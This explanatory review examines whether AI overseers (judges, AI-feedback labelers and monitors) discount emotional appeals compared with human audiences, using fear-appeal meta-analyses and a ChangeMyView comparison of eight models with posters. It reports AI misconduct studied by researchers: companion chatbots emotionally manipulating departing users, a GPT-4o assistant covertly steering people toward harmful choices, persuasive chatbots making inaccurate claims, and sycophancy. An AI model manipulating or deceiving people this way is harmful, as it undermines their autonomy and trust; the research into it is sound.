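# Do AI overseers discount emotional appeals that move people?

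## What do AI overseers judge, and what would it mean to discount emotion?

An AI overseer is a model that evaluates the output of another model. Most are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Organisations use overseers because people cannot keep up with all the text that AI systems produce. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that experts need substantial effort to annotate a few thousand outputs, which a deployed system can generate in seconds. Some of this text, such as fundraising letters, sales chats, health advice and campaign messages, aims to persuade people. Persuaders have long used emotion alongside argument, so it matters whether an overseer gives emotional appeals about as much weight as the people who will read them do.

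Overseers work in three roles. As a judge, a model checks whether another model's answer is good. Kumar and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked an assistant what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged an error because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

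An overseer can also supply training labels. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a condolence note and the chatbot drafts two. A second model picks the better draft, and developers use its choice, along with many others, to train the chatbot further. These labels are called AI feedback. Developers often use them to fit a reward model, then train the chatbot to score higher on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as a substitution. P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that the AI prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ given the request x, replaces P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the same probability for a person. Where the two differ systematically, training can carry the difference into the chatbot.

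Finally, a monitor watches a system already in use. A phone company might run a chatbot for customers who want to cancel, and have a second model read each reply before it is sent and hold back any meant to frighten or shame the customer into staying.

In much of the research on how models treat emotion, the models rate text that people wrote, such as forum posts and debate speeches. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) separates such work ("LLM-as-annotator") from the evaluation of model-written text ("LLM-as-evaluator"). Only the second is oversight in the strict sense. Findings about human-written text probably apply to oversight to some degree, but that is an inference.

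### Logos, pathos and ethos

Aristotle divided persuasion into three kinds of appeal, and researchers still use the Greek names. Logos is appeal to reasoning and evidence, pathos is appeal to the audience's emotions, and ethos is appeal to the credibility of the speaker. A message asking people to give blood could take any of the three forms:

- Logos: "A clinic can separate one donation into red cells, platelets and plasma, so a single visit can help more than one patient."
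- Pathos: "Tonight a father is sitting beside his daughter's hospital bed, waiting for blood that has not come."
- Ethos: "I have been a trauma nurse for twenty years, and I give blood every time I am allowed to."

Real messages rarely appeal to emotion alone. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, had a model label about 6,000 replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. About 41% of the replies used logos alone, 15% used all three appeals, and 1% used pathos alone. Studies that use emotional messages from ordinary life are therefore mostly studying messages that mix emotion with other appeals.

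The categories also overlap. Chen and colleagues' labelling instructions use a warning that antibiotics will threaten the next generation as an example of pathos, and the testimony of someone who has lived beside a pipeline since childhood as an example of ethos. The warning could also count as logos, and the testimony as pathos. The instructions allow for this by letting a reply carry several labels.

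### Rating an argument, predicting its effect, being moved by it

An overseer might respond to the message about the father and daughter in three ways. It might rate how good an argument the message is, predict how far the message will move other people, or be moved itself, changing its own decision. Studies often mix these tasks, and an answer that is right for one can be wrong for another.

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) collects the standard definitions of argument quality, which cover part of this question. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it. It is effective if it persuades the target audience. An emotional appeal succeeds if it creates emotions that make the audience more open to the author's arguments. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), which has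 models compare arguments in pairs, accordingly lists emotional appeal under effectiveness, with credibility and clarity, and not under cogency. The line about the father offers almost no premises, so a judge of cogency should rate it low. Its effectiveness depends on what potential donors do after reading it, which a judge can't determine by examining its logic.

A single overall score for argument strength can measure different things in different studies. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) compares two widely used datasets that are both meant to measure argument strength. In the first, 15 to 17 people read each short debate argument and said whether they would recommend it, as it stood, to a friend preparing a speech, leaving aside their own opinion. The second comes from the forum ChangeMyView, where the author of the original post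 awards a "delta" to a reply that changed their mind. Debate arguments that told a personal story scored about 0.18 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, while forum replies that told one had about 15% higher odds of earning a delta.

One would expect that pattern if rated quality and actual persuasion can differ, though the evidence is thin. Fewer than 1% of the debate arguments told a story, since the organisers had asked for short, impersonal ones, and storytelling explained less than half a percent of the variation in either dataset. When Quensel and colleagues let features interact in a fuller statistical model, the effect of stories became positive in both datasets. Specific emotions mostly had similar effects in the two datasets, with fear helping and guilt hurting. So the datasets differ more on stories than on emotion in general.

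Predicting what will move other people is hard. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, and his coauthors asked campaign professionals and members of the public to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 political issues. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the professionals did no better than the public. A model that predicts badly may be failing at something most people fail at too. It may also lack information, since a judge of persuasion usually sees the message without knowing anything about the readers. Kumar and colleagues found that judges without the source material missed errors that cheaper judges with it caught.

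The clearest cases of models being swayed come from studies in which the model makes the decision. For example, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) has models decide hard legal questions after reading competing arguments, then compares the results with human experts' ratings of the arguments' strength.

Other experiments are harder to classify. Chen and colleagues used two prompts with the same forum replies. The first-person prompt tells the model that it wrote the original post and asks whether the reply has changed its view. The observer prompt tells it to predict, as an outsider, whether the reply changed the author's view. It is not obvious whether a model playing a Reddit user is being moved or is predicting how such a user would react. Still, the wording makes a large difference. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, gave the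 same verdict under both prompts only 41% of the time.

The human side of the comparison has a similar problem. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, asked people which of two texts they found more convincing. This measures perceived convincingness, not how much a person's view changed after reading. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes from earlier research that people who come to think better of a message do not necessarily change their attitude on the issue.

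The same response to emotion can be right as a verdict but wrong as a prediction of how human judges would rule. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. In one version, the defendant deeply regretted the violence and had joined a reconciliation commission after the war. In another, he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The experiment treats these details as legally irrelevant because the appeal was about what the law requires for aiding and abetting, though Posner and Saran concede that a judge could argue that remorse is relevant to intent. The experimenters also varied whether an earlier ruling supported upholding or reversing the conviction.

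When the earlier ruling favoured upholding the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs. Only about 40% of the human judges who saw that version did the same. GPT-4o did better than the judges if the task is to apply the law, but "uphold" would have been wrong for about six judges in ten if the task had been to forecast their votes. The percentage is based on few people, since 31 judges were spread over four versions, but the difference between the two tasks does not depend on the exact figure.

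### Measuring the emotional discount

A model that rates emotional messages low may simply be hard to please. To isolate its treatment of emotion, one has to ask how much lower it rates emotional messages than other messages, and then how far people do the same. The emotional discount, D, is the difference between those two gaps:

D = (h_E − h_C) − (m_E − m_C)

Here h is the share of messages that persuaded people, and m is the share that the model judges persuasive. The subscript E marks emotional messages, and C marks comparison messages, such as those that rely on evidence. A positive D means the model discounts emotional messages more than human audiences do, and a negative D means it gives them more credit than people do.

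The figures below are invented.

| | Emotional messages | Comparison messages | Gap | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | −10 points | |
| Model A | 25% | 50% | −25 points | 15 points |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | −10 points | 0 points |

Model A rates the comparison messages as people do but rates the emotional ones lower, so its discount is −10 − (−25) = 15 points. Model B rates emotional messages even lower than Model A does, but its ratings of the other messages are just as far below people's, so its discount is zero.

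Model B's discount of zero depends on measuring in percentage points. People in this example found emotional messages four-fifths as persuasive as the comparison messages (40 against 50). For Model B, they were two-thirds as persuasive (20 against 30), so by ratios it discounts emotion somewhat. Both measures are worth checking when a model and its human audience start from very different levels.

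D also depends on whose reactions are used to measure h. The court experiment allows a rough calculation if h and m are the shares of decisions in the defendant's favour, E is the version with the sympathetic defendant, and C is the version with the unsympathetic one. The differences that Posner and Saran report imply that GPT-4o's discount is about 43 percentage points relative to the federal judges, but about 6 relative to 91 law students who decided the same appeal.

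The model must also have judged the same thing that h measures. Suppose a researcher asks the model to rate cogency and compares its ratings with the share of readers who changed their minds. D will probably be positive, because emotion doesn't count toward cogency but may sway readers. That wouldn't show that the model misjudged readers' reactions, since it wasn't asked about them.

Many comparisons of models with people report a single figure for overall agreement rather than results for each type of appeal, so D cannot be calculated from them. Two common measures are Cohen's kappa and rank correlation. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same label beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people on Chen and colleagues' team reached 0.66 when labelling the same 100 replies for logos, pathos and ethos; values up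 to 0.20 conventionally count as "slight". Rank correlation measures whether two sets of scores put the same items in the same order, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. A model that scored every message 20 points lower than people did would still have a rank correlation of 1 with the human scores, because the order would be the same.

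## How much do emotional appeals move people?

The human part of the emotional discount is h_E − h_C, which measures how much more people respond to emotional messages than to comparison messages. If that difference is small or negative, a model that rates emotional messages low may be judging them accurately. Psychologists have run experiments on emotional messages for more than sixty years, and a large share of those experiments concern fear.

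### Fear appeals

A fear appeal describes the harm that will come to people who ignore its advice. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a fear appeal and a comparison group received a milder message or none. The experimenters then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average the fear appeals worked, with an effect of d = 0.29, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.29 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group). The average person in the fear group ended up closer to the message's advice than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the appeals had no effect.

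Fear appeals did better when they included an efficacy statement, which says that the recommended action works or that readers are able to take it. They also did better when they described the harm as severe and likely to affect the reader, when they recommended a single act such as a vaccination instead of a lasting habit such as exercise, and when a larger share of the audience were women. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and no support for an older theory that very frightening messages fail because people stop paying attention.

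Other researchers are less confident that frightening messages work when they offer no remedy. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31).

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, then tested the two kinds of assurance separately. Across 158 comparisons, fear appeals that told people the remedy works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people they could carry it out made almost no difference. The overall effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.31, close to the 2015 figure, but this is weak confirmation because the two analyses share many studies.

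Telling people that the remedy works gives them a reason to act, so it appeals to logic as much as to emotion. The fear appeals that move people most therefore combine the two, and the same experiments provide weaker evidence that fear works on its own.

Only 71 of the 248 samples in the 2015 analysis included a direct measure of fear, so the result is about frightening content, whether or not readers felt frightened. This is a smaller problem for judging an overseer, because an overseer also sees only the content.

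A bigger problem is that the 2015 analysis's comparison groups pooled people who saw a milder message with people who saw no message at all. Part of its 0.29 may therefore come from seeing any message on the subject. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) left the analysis out of their review, *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, for this reason. The emotional discount requires comparing one message with another, and they collected 30 meta-analyses that do so, covering 1,149 studies. The table gives six of the 30 message design choices. Effects are correlations (r), and for small effects d is about twice r. The last column is a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would plausibly fall.

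| Choice of message | Studies | Average advantage (r) | Plausible range in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence over less | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Vivid over plain | 37 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Strong threat over weak threat | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Story over no story | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Identifiable victim over unidentified | 41 | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.27 |
| Statistics over a story, as evidence | 16 | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |

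A stronger threat makes a message slightly more persuasive on average, but the next study could easily find that it makes the message less persuasive. Adding evidence has a larger average effect and is one of only two choices among the 30 whose range stays above zero. These results suggest that the difference in how well emotional and other messages persuade people is small on average and varies a good deal from case to case. Both kinds of message can still persuade well when the difference between them is small.

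### Facts and stories in political conversations

The largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots also favour evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model for an average of about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

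The researchers randomly assigned each persuading model one of eight prompts. In one, they told the model simply to be as persuasive as possible. In another, they told it to present as many facts and as much evidence as it could, and in a third, to use personal experiences and compelling stories. Other prompts called for moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own moral values, or deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before arguing.

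The information prompt moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The second-best prompt beat the basic prompt by only 1.4 points, so storytelling added at most that much. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation across prompts was 0.76, but with so few prompts, the uncertainty ranges from 0.05 to 0.99. The claims may not fully explain the difference, since a prompt that asks for facts could also change a model's tone and confidence.

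The persuasive claims were often wrong. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o received the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, since telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. But a message can look like a logical appeal and still mislead, so a judge that trusts factual language and distrusts emotional language would suspect the wrong messages here.

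These experiments are weaker evidence about emotion than about facts. None of the eight prompts told the model to make people afraid, guilty or sorry for someone. The storytelling prompt comes closest, but a chatbot's stories may be less persuasive because it has no personal experiences to share. Models given the other prompts could also use emotion. The experiments do show that, on policy questions, a model told to supply evidence persuades people more than one told to tell stories.

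Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that ready access to information could let AI out-persuade even elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since found that AI was more persuasive in written conversation than a group of competitive debaters that included four world champions.

### When emotional pressure changes behaviour

A message can change more than policy opinions. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied whether people actually leave a chatbot after saying goodbye. AI companions are chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or confidants, and many of these companies earn more the longer people stay.

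The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular companion apps and say goodbye to each one 200 times. Five of the apps answered with some form of emotional manipulation 37% of the time. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

They then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

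| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Messages the person then sent (average) | Seconds the person then stayed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| A pretend grab at the person's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| A protest that the person is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea that Jessie needs the person | 0.93 | 42 |

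All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye. The hint, which arouses curiosity, had the strongest effect, and the plea, the most openly emotional reply, had the weakest. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt and tested which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic, as people wrote back to object. Guilt explained none of the engagement, a result the researchers had thought likely after a single short chat with a stranger.

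Many people who stayed longer still intended to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person had written back after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was being polite ("You take care of yourself too"). Politeness may explain some of the difference between the manipulative replies and the ordinary goodbye, because the goodbye closed the conversation while the manipulative replies invited an answer. Adding a friendly but unemotional question as a seventh reply would have helped to separate the effect of politeness from that of the emotional appeals.

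These emotional appeals kept people in the app longer, but most of them didn't change what people wanted. In a later experiment, the same tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, and needy and coercive language had the strongest negative effects.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied choices instead, in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

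One group of participants had a neutral assistant. A second group had an assistant with a secret aim of steering them towards a particular harmful option. A third had an assistant with the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, including charm and guilt trips.

When making decisions about purchases, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the secretly motivated assistant and 60% with the one that also had the list. With the neutral assistant, the rate was 28% in the paper's results section but 36% in its abstract. For decisions about personal difficulties, the rate was about 42% with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one.

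So the list of tactics added nothing to these rates. The experiment can't rule out that emotional tactics work, because the prompt for both manipulative assistants told them to reason about the user's emotions and vulnerabilities, and the one without the list may have used emotional tactics anyway. The assistant with the list rarely used the harsher tactics. Guilt trips made up 2% of its replies about purchases and 5% of those about personal difficulties, while attempts to make the user feel good made up 30% and 46%. The experiment shows that an assistant with a hidden aim can steer people without the list, but it remains unclear how much of the steering worked through emotion.

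### Emotion and the detection of bad arguments

Emotion might also help a message indirectly, by making readers worse at noticing that its argument is poor. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 short arguments that each contained a known fallacy, such as generalising from one case or attacking the opponent instead of the argument. Four language models rewrote them to be more emotional while trying to keep the faulty logic, producing 800 new versions. The models added a personal story or a mental image, or swapped in loaded words. For instance, in an argument that people who don't like K-pop are racist, "don't like" became "hate".

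Three people then read each argument, said which fallacy, if any, it contained, named the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing it was. They called 91% of the original arguments fallacious, but only 86% of the emotional rewrites. Their F1 score for naming the right fallacy also fell by 14.5%. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and is higher when readers catch more of the true cases of each fallacy and raise fewer false alarms.

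Readers found the emotional versions barely more convincing, though, rating them just 0.04 standard deviations higher. Loaded words made the fallacies harder to identify and, if anything, made the arguments slightly less convincing. Most of the arguments were so weak that readers gave them the lowest possible rating, which left little room for differences to appear.

Readers' F1 score for spotting fallacies varied with the emotion they reported: 0.53 for enjoyment, 0.44 for no emotion, 0.34 for sadness and 0.28 for fear. These figures call for more caution than the overall drop, because the experimenters could not assign feelings at random. Careless readers, for example, might both miss fallacies and report more fear. Readers also felt no emotion in nearly half of cases, and in a separate check, 74% of the time human judges saw a different emotion in the text from the one the model had aimed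 for.

There was no set of unemotional rewrites for comparison, so some of the overall drop could come from rewording a clear textbook example, whatever the tone.

### Why ratings of persuasiveness are a poor yardstick

Many studies, including Chen and Eger's, use ratings of this kind, but the ratings are a poor guide to whether a message convinces people.

Health campaigns give the best evidence, because their designers often test draft messages by asking people which seems more persuasive. In 2018, Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, reviewed 151 pairs of messages that had both these ratings and a measure of actual persuasion. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. The ratings may help a little in predicting which message is more effective.

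Defenders of ratings usually cite their correlation with people's attitudes. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude on the subject. They concluded that ratings are useful for choosing messages.

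That correlation is across people, however, and choosing a message requires comparing messages. In an invented example, three people read message A, rate it 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and shift their views by 1, 3 and 5 points. Three others read message B, rate it 3, 5 and 7, and shift by 2, 4 and 6 points. Across all six readers, ratings and shifts have a strong correlation of 0.83. Yet message A has the higher average rating (6 against 5) and message B moves people further on average (4 points against 3), so someone choosing by ratings would pick the less persuasive message.

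A model could therefore match human ratings exactly and still predict persuasion badly, while one that rates emotional messages lower than people do may still predict their effects accurately.

### The emotion, the topic and the outcome

How much emotion moves people depends on the emotion, the topic of the message and what the researchers measure, so even good measurements don't give a single human benchmark for judging a model.

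Whether emotion helps or hurts a message depends on the emotion. In the fallacy experiment, readers who felt fear, sadness or enjoyment rated arguments about 0.3 standard deviations more convincing than average. Readers who felt anger or disgust rated them less convincing than readers who felt nothing did. These ratings have the problems just described, but they are a reason to treat emotions separately. A model that marked down angry messages but not sad ones might judge them much as its audience does, and a single average across all emotional messages would hide this.

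Differences between topics are larger. Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals had an effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer and 0.52 for messages about vaccines, weight and various diseases. The effect was 0.13 for driving and 0.06 for environmental and social concerns. The driving figure comes from only six comparisons, and messages on different topics also differ in other ways. Still, a model that predicted small effects from fear appeals would greatly underestimate the effect of those about cancer, though it would be roughly right about environmental ones.

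Emotional appeals tend to change what people think more than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, reports that fear appeals affected attitudes more than they affected intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

The ranking of messages seems more stable than the size of their effects. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which draws on 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation, reports that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A model that correctly picked which of two vaccination messages would change attitudes more would probably also have picked the one that changed behaviour more, but it could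 still greatly overestimate how many people would get vaccinated.

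## What did the most direct comparison of models and people find?

Chen and colleagues compared eight models with the people who wrote posts on ChangeMyView, a forum where posters award a delta to any reply that changes their view. Measuring the emotional discount directly requires a record of which messages persuaded people, which the deltas provide, and responses from models to the same messages.

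The discussions date from January 2013 to August 2015 and come from a collection that Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) assembled for *Winning Arguments*. Chen and colleagues selected direct replies to a post that earned a delta without further discussion. They paired each one with a random unsuccessful reply to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs (6,032 replies) across 2,262 posts.

Each model read a post and a single reply, not a pair, and gave a true-or-false verdict on whether the reply had changed the poster's view. The eight models ranged from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to GPT-5.5, the strongest of the group. All results before the discussion of the observer prompt below come from the first-person prompt, which has the model take the role of the poster.

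### Agreement with the posters

The models' verdicts matched the posters' only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa ran from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Exactly half of the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right half the time, and kappa depends only on the model's accuracy, a:

κ = (a − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2a − 1

The models were therefore right about 54% to 59% of the time.

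The models had similar error rates but erred in different directions. Chen and colleagues call a model resistant if most of its errors were rejecting replies that had worked, and receptive if most were accepting replies that had failed. GLM-4.7, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B were resistant. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 were receptive, and MiniMax-M2.5 made both errors about equally often. The table shows the two extremes and the model in the middle, with errors as a share of all verdicts. The last column is calculated from the other two, as 50% minus the successes the model missed plus its false alarms.

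| Model | Successes missed | False alarms | Replies judged persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (most resistant) | 30.9% | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.7% | 21.8% | 50.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (most receptive) | 8.0% | 37.6% | 79.6% |

Other people are also bad at guessing what changed a poster's mind, so the models' low agreement doesn't show that they judge persuasion differently from people in general. Hidey and McKeown (2018), in *Persuasive Influence Detection*, had online workers read 200 discussions from the same forum, each with one argument that had earned a delta and one that hadn't. The workers had to spend at least five minutes on each discussion and explain their answers. Their majority verdict on whether an argument had convinced the poster was right 57% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.14, well within the models' range. When they had to choose the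 more convincing of the two arguments, they were right 55% of the time.

The comparison is rough because the workers saw everything the challenger had written, while the models saw only the opening reply. Still, the workers' results suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of predicting one stranger's reaction. Such reactions are partly predictable, though, since a small neural network that Hidey and McKeown trained on thousands of these discussions picked the successful argument in 72% of the same pairs.

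The models in Chen and colleagues' study agreed with one another more than they agreed with the posters, and kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55. The models seem to share some way of judging arguments. Outside human readers would need to judge the same replies to show whether only models judge this way.

Emotion can explain very little of the overall disagreement. Replies that relied on emotion alone made up 1% of the data, so getting every one of them wrong would add only one percentage point to a model's error rate of 41% to 46%. Other differences affected more replies. For example, replies that introduced words absent from the original post did better with people but worse with models. Models and people also agreed about equally often whether the post made a claim about facts, values or policy. If models often misjudged emotion, one might expect them to do worse on values.

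### Replies that relied on emotion alone

These purely emotional replies changed the poster's mind 41.67% of the time, but the models judged them persuasive only 24.34% of the time on average. This gap is Chen and colleagues' main evidence that models discount emotion.

One percent of 6,032 replies is about 60, and 25 successes out of 60 is the only count near that size that gives 41.67%. The average model judged about 15 of the 60 persuasive, so the gap between people and models is about ten replies.

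The human rate is uncertain because it is based on only 60 replies. If they are a random sample of purely emotional replies, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 30% to 54%. The models' average is below that range, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

These replies also did worse with people than the average of 50%, which was set by design. But the interval includes 50% too, so purely emotional replies may be no less persuasive than others on this forum.

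For the emotional discount, the obvious comparison is with replies that used logos alone, which made up 41% of the data. The models judged 50.1% of those persuasive. Chen and colleagues give the human rate only as a point on a chart, without stating the number, but their other figures confine it to a fairly narrow range:

- Half of all replies succeeded. After subtracting the groups whose success rates Chen and colleagues state, the remaining replies must have succeeded about 49% of the time on average. These are the replies that used logos alone, logos with pathos, or logos with ethos.
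- Chen and colleagues report that combined appeals did better than single ones. Logos alone should therefore be at or below that average of 49%.
- They also report that replies with all three appeals did best, at 57.08%. Even if both of the two-appeal groups did equally well, logos alone would have to be at about 41%.

With h_C between 41% and 49%, the formula gives:

D = (41.67 − h_C) − (24.34 − 50.1) ≈ 67.4 − h_C

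The discount is therefore about 18 to 26 percentage points. Uncertainty in the human rate for emotional replies widens this range to about 7 to 39 points, and a different set of 60 replies would also change the models' average somewhat. In relative terms, purely emotional replies were at least 85% as persuasive as purely logical ones for people, but about half as persuasive for the models.

So the models as a group probably discounted purely emotional replies, though the size of the discount is very uncertain and may vary widely between models. The 24.34% is an average over models as different as GLM-4.7, which judged a third of all replies persuasive, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which judged four-fifths persuasive. We can't conclude from it that every model discounts emotion, or that the strongest one does.

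### Emotion combined with other appeals

Most emotional replies on the forum also used logic or credibility, and there is little sign of a discount in the mixed groups with stated figures. The table applies the same formula to these groups, comparing each with replies that used logic (logos) alone.

| Appeals in the reply | Share of replies | Changed the poster's mind | Models judged persuasive | Discount (D) |
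|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathos alone | 1.0% | 41.67% | 24.34% | 18 to 26 points |
| Pathos and ethos | at most 1.4% | 42.86% | 49.08% | −5 to 3 points |
| Logos, pathos and ethos | 15.2% | 57.08% | 65.93% | −8 to 0 points |

Replies with all three appeals did better with models than with people. Purely logical replies also did slightly better with models, so D for replies with all three appeals is between zero and minus 8 points. This result is much more reliable than the one for purely emotional replies because it is based on about 900 replies.

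Adding appeals to credibility (ethos) to emotional appeals (pathos) doubled the models' acceptance rate, from 24% to 49%, but hardly changed the human rate. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to credibility and too little to emotion. If so, the two errors could cancel out in replies that contain both. Their definition of ethos includes references to authoritative sources, so some of what they count as credibility is close to evidence.

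The best way to isolate the effect of emotion would be to compare replies that appealed to both logic and emotion (logos and pathos) with those that appealed to logic alone. Replies that used both are the largest mixed group, at 26% of the data, but Chen and colleagues don't give numerical success rates for them.

Length could also affect these comparisons, because the success rates for each appeal don't adjust for it. A reply that makes three kinds of appeal is probably longer than a reply that makes one, and longer replies did better with both people and models. But length is unlikely to explain the low marks that models gave purely emotional replies. It made slightly more difference to people than to models, so if those replies were short, that should have hurt them at least as much with people.

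Chen and colleagues also measured emotional wording directly, using lists that rate words for arousal (how intense a word is) and valence (how pleasant it is). "Terrorism" scores high on arousal and "librarian" scores low, while "sunshine" scores high on valence and "murder" scores low. Neither score significantly predicted the posters' decisions or the models' verdicts. For the models, the p-value for arousal was 0.99, so the data show practically no sign of an effect in either direction. The models therefore don't appear to mark replies down for emotional vocabulary. Something else about the 60 purely emotional replies, such as their lack of stated reasons, probably counted against them.

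The evidence about which wording persuades people is mixed. Tan and colleagues had found in the same collection that successful arguments used calmer words than unsuccessful ones on the same topic. They tested each feature separately, while Chen and colleagues tested arousal and valence alongside 38 other features, some of which overlap, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

Other studies of the forum also disagree about whether emotion helps persuade people. *Analyzing the Semantic Types of Claims and Premises* (Hidey, Musi and colleagues, 2017) found, in a sample of 78 discussions, that premises combining logos and pathos were more common in successful discussions (23%) than in unsuccessful ones (17%). *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) found no relationship between emotional appeals and success (p = 0.805), but its category for emotional appeals also covered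 personal attacks and rhetorical questions, while a separate category for empathy and rapport was clearly associated with success. Chen and colleagues would count an appeal to empathy as pathos, so their study and *Change My View?* differ partly in what they call emotional.

### The observer prompt

The observer prompt, which requires a prediction about the poster, is closer to oversight than the first-person prompt because an overseer usually reads a message meant for someone else.

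Under the observer prompt, all eight models became resistant, meaning they missed successful persuasion far more often than they raised false alarms. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed the most. It judged about 80% of replies persuasive under the first-person prompt and about 20% under the observer prompt, but its overall error rate hardly changed, going from 46% to 47%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the first-person prompt encourages sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is addressing them. A model playing the poster may give in to the challenger's argument because the argument is addressed to it, a pressure that an observer doesn't face. People tend to make the opposite error, thinking that persuasive messages affect others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect.

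The models may also have expected most replies to fail, as they do on the real forum. Tan and colleagues found that about 70% of the posts with active discussions ended with no change of view, and the average discussion had dozens of replies, so someone who knew the forum would rightly predict failure for almost any single reply. Half of the replies in Chen and colleagues' test set had succeeded, but the prompt didn't tell the models this. The models underestimated persuasion in this balanced set under the observer prompt, but they might not do so on the forum as a whole.

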